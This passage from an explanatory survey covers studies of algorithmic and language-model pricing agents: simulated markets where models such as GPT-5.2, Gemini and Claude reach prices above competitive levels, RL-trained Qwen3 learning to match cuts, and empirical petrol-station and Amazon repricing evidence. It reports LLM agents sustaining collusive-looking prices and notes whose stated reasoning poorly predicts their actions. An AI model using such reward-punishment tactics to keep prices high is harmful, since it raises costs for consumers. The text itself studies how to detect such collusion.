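Only GPT-5.2 responded more strongly than a firm interested only in current profit would. Its notes often contained a rule to match a rival's price cut immediately without going lower. In the session at 1.81, it followed this rule when instructed to maximise long-run profit. When Tran and Yu told it to ignore the future, it no longer matched the cut in full, even though it had the same notes. This is the best evidence that an untrained language model uses a reward-punishment strategy, although only two of the eight sessions settled at cartel-like prices between the Nash and monopoly levels.

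The loss from undercutting is less informative. In the last two rows, undercutting lost about the same amount with and without full matching, because the cut also changed the undercutting program's own later prices. The gpt-oss models priced so close to the Nash level that a 10 percent cut would lose money even if the rival did not react.

Other language models charged high prices for reasons unrelated to their rivals. Tran and Yu tested six open models with simpler instructions, including one that they tested both with and without written reasoning. In six of these seven cases, multiplying all costs and prices by ten changed how far the model priced above the Nash level. This multiplication only changes the units and leaves every equilibrium the same, so these models probably relied on rules of thumb tied to the numbers they read.

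### Training language models in the market

Tran and Yu also trained small language models with reinforcement learning, which changes the models' weights. They mostly used Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with about 0.6 billion weights. When trained against copies of itself, it learned to set its price at its cost plus a fixed amount, regardless of its rival's price. The resulting price was close to the Nash level.

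Training against a rival that played tit-for-tat taught the model to keep its price high to avoid punishment. When two copies of the trained model then played each other, both charged about 2.00, slightly above the monopoly price. Neither had learned to punish the other for cutting its price by 10 percent, so the cut was profitable.

Another training partner undercut the monopoly price in about half of all periods, unless a costly price war stopped it for ten periods. The model learned to match price cuts by training against this partner. Two copies of the model again charged about 2.00, but a 10 percent cut was now unprofitable in four of nine training runs. Cuts of up to 5 percent were still profitable, because above the monopoly price even full matching does not cancel the gain from a small cut.

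The model never learned to start the price war, although doing so early in a session would have earned more than matching. It tried one only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to undercutting per training run. Q-learners, which try every price, learned the price war in 49 of 50 runs with 30 times as much experience as the language model, but in only one run in 50 with the same amount.

When Tran and Yu inserted a price war into one in ten of the model's responses during training, the model learned to use price wars in all four runs. But in three of those runs, copies of the model used price wars only in situations like those where Tran and Yu had inserted them. A language model can therefore represent and learn a punishment strategy, but its earlier training makes some responses so rare that reinforcement learning has little chance to reward them.

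### Markets with different models

Competing firms may well use different language models. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put inexpensive models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek in a four-firm version of the standard market, where the Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Each combination of models played 20 runs of 200 periods, and the table gives averages for the last 50 periods.

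| Models in the market | Profit gain | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

Opening prices had a lasting effect. Every Gemini firm started at 3.00 and every Claude firm at 2.50. Prices usually fell during the first 30 periods. They then stopped changing in most markets without GPT, while GPT's prices kept drifting.

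In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices stayed at 3.00. The models wrote in their notes that this was a stable cooperative equilibrium, but each firm earned only about 0.03 per period, compared with 0.08 at the Nash price. A firm that cut its price to about 1.80 would have earned 0.54 in that period. The threat of a permanent return to the Nash price could not have deterred the cut, because the firm would have earned more at the Nash price than at 3.00.

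Lee recorded how firms reacted when a rival newly undercut them, without forcing any price cuts. After period 30, Gemini firms that had just been undercut lowered their price in the next period 22 percent of the time, and Claude firms 18 percent. They changed their prices in only 8 and 3 percent of all periods, respectively, so undercutting did make a cut more likely, but the undercut firms usually did not lower their prices. In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek firms, DeepSeek charged about six cents less than Gemini on average and had a profit gain of 87 percent, compared with Gemini's 59 percent. Gemini's occasional responses did not make this undercutting unprofitable.

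The models' notes were again a poor guide to their prices. DeepSeek mentioned price wars in 53 percent of its notes and Claude in 4 percent, yet prices were much higher in Claude's own markets than in DeepSeek's.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) finds that language models can also keep prices high when the products are identical and the cheapest firm takes all the sales. The gain from a small undercut is especially large in such a market. The paper avoids the term "algorithmic collusion" because of its legal connotations.

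### German petrol stations

Researchers who study real markets usually see prices but not the programs that set them. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had detailed price data but no list of the stations that used the software, so they looked for sudden, lasting changes in several measures of pricing behaviour. About 30 percent of stations showed such changes in more than one measure within four weeks, mostly in mid-2017.

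Simply comparing stations with and without the software could mislead, because a station might adopt it when it already expects higher margins. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption decisions at the brand's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt, since those decisions should depend less on conditions at any one station.

Adoption raised margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. In the 2020 version of the study, Assad and colleagues found that margins in two-station markets rose by 28 percent when both stations adopted and did not change when only one did.

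The software evidently affected competition, since better forecasts of demand alone should also have helped stations without competitors. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) argues that a single firm with a superior algorithm can raise prices without collusion, but that explanation does not fit the two-station results well. The results are consistent with punishment, but also with rules that match a rival's price and with price experiments that become correlated because both stations use similar software.

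### Repricing on Amazon

*Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, by Leon Musolff, uses data from a company that sets prices for independent sellers on Amazon. The data include about 1.3 billion notifications of price changes for about 860,000 products between August 2018 and March 2020. They also show which pricing rules the company's clients used, so some of the strategies in this market are known.

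Most of the rules are simple. The program charges slightly less than the cheapest relevant competitor until it reaches the seller's chosen minimum price. Some programs then stay there, while others reset to a high price and start undercutting again.

Sellers that began to use repricing software lowered their prices by 17 percent, and market prices fell by 10 percent. But when a seller adopted resetting in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, market prices eventually rose by 11.4 percent, because competitors raised their prices too. Musolff's model suggests that the average price over such a cycle would be the monopoly price, although cycles were still relatively rare in the data.

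A seller that follows an undercutting rule does not reward a rival for keeping its price high, because it undercuts the rival whether that price is high or low. Yet a chart of these prices could easily look like collusion with occasional punishment, since one seller undercuts another, prices fall, and both return to a high price.

Even a complete record of prices can leave part of a pricing rule unknown. Musolff proves that when one seller only undercuts and the other also resets, many equilibria have identical prices and profits but different minimum prices for the undercutting seller. The other seller always resets before prices get that low, so no one can tell from the data how low the first seller would have gone.

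### What code and controlled price changes would add

Suppose one petrol station cuts its price, its competitor follows the next day, and both return to the old price within a week. The competitor may have punished the cut, or its program may match every price change. Both stations may have reacted to the same change in demand, or their programs may have experimented at the same time. Or the competitor's program may still be learning and have changed its estimates after losing sales.

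Stable prices are even less informative, because they contain no price cuts that would show how a model responds. The language models that Tran and Yu trained against tit-for-tat and against the undercutting rival both ended up charging about 2.00 in nearly every period. A regression on those prices could not distinguish the models that matched a cut from those that ignored it.

A controlled price change solves part of this problem. If a firm cuts its price at random times, the cuts will not systematically coincide with changes in demand or with the rival's experiments. An investigator can then compare the rival's response with the one that would maximise the rival's current profit. Raising the price at other times would show whether the rival follows every change. The cuts should also vary in size and length, since Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that a plan lasting many periods can be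 profitable even when a single cut is not.

An investigator can rule out punishment from the program's code alone if the state contains neither the rivals' prices nor anything affected by them. If the state space is small enough, an investigator with a frozen copy can also calculate the most profitable way to undercut the program. With a language model, neither the weights nor the written plans reliably reveal the strategy, so the investigator would have to run copies of the model and force price cuts, as Tran and Yu did. If a program keeps learning, the investigator can switch learning off in a copy and see whether the response to a price cut remains.
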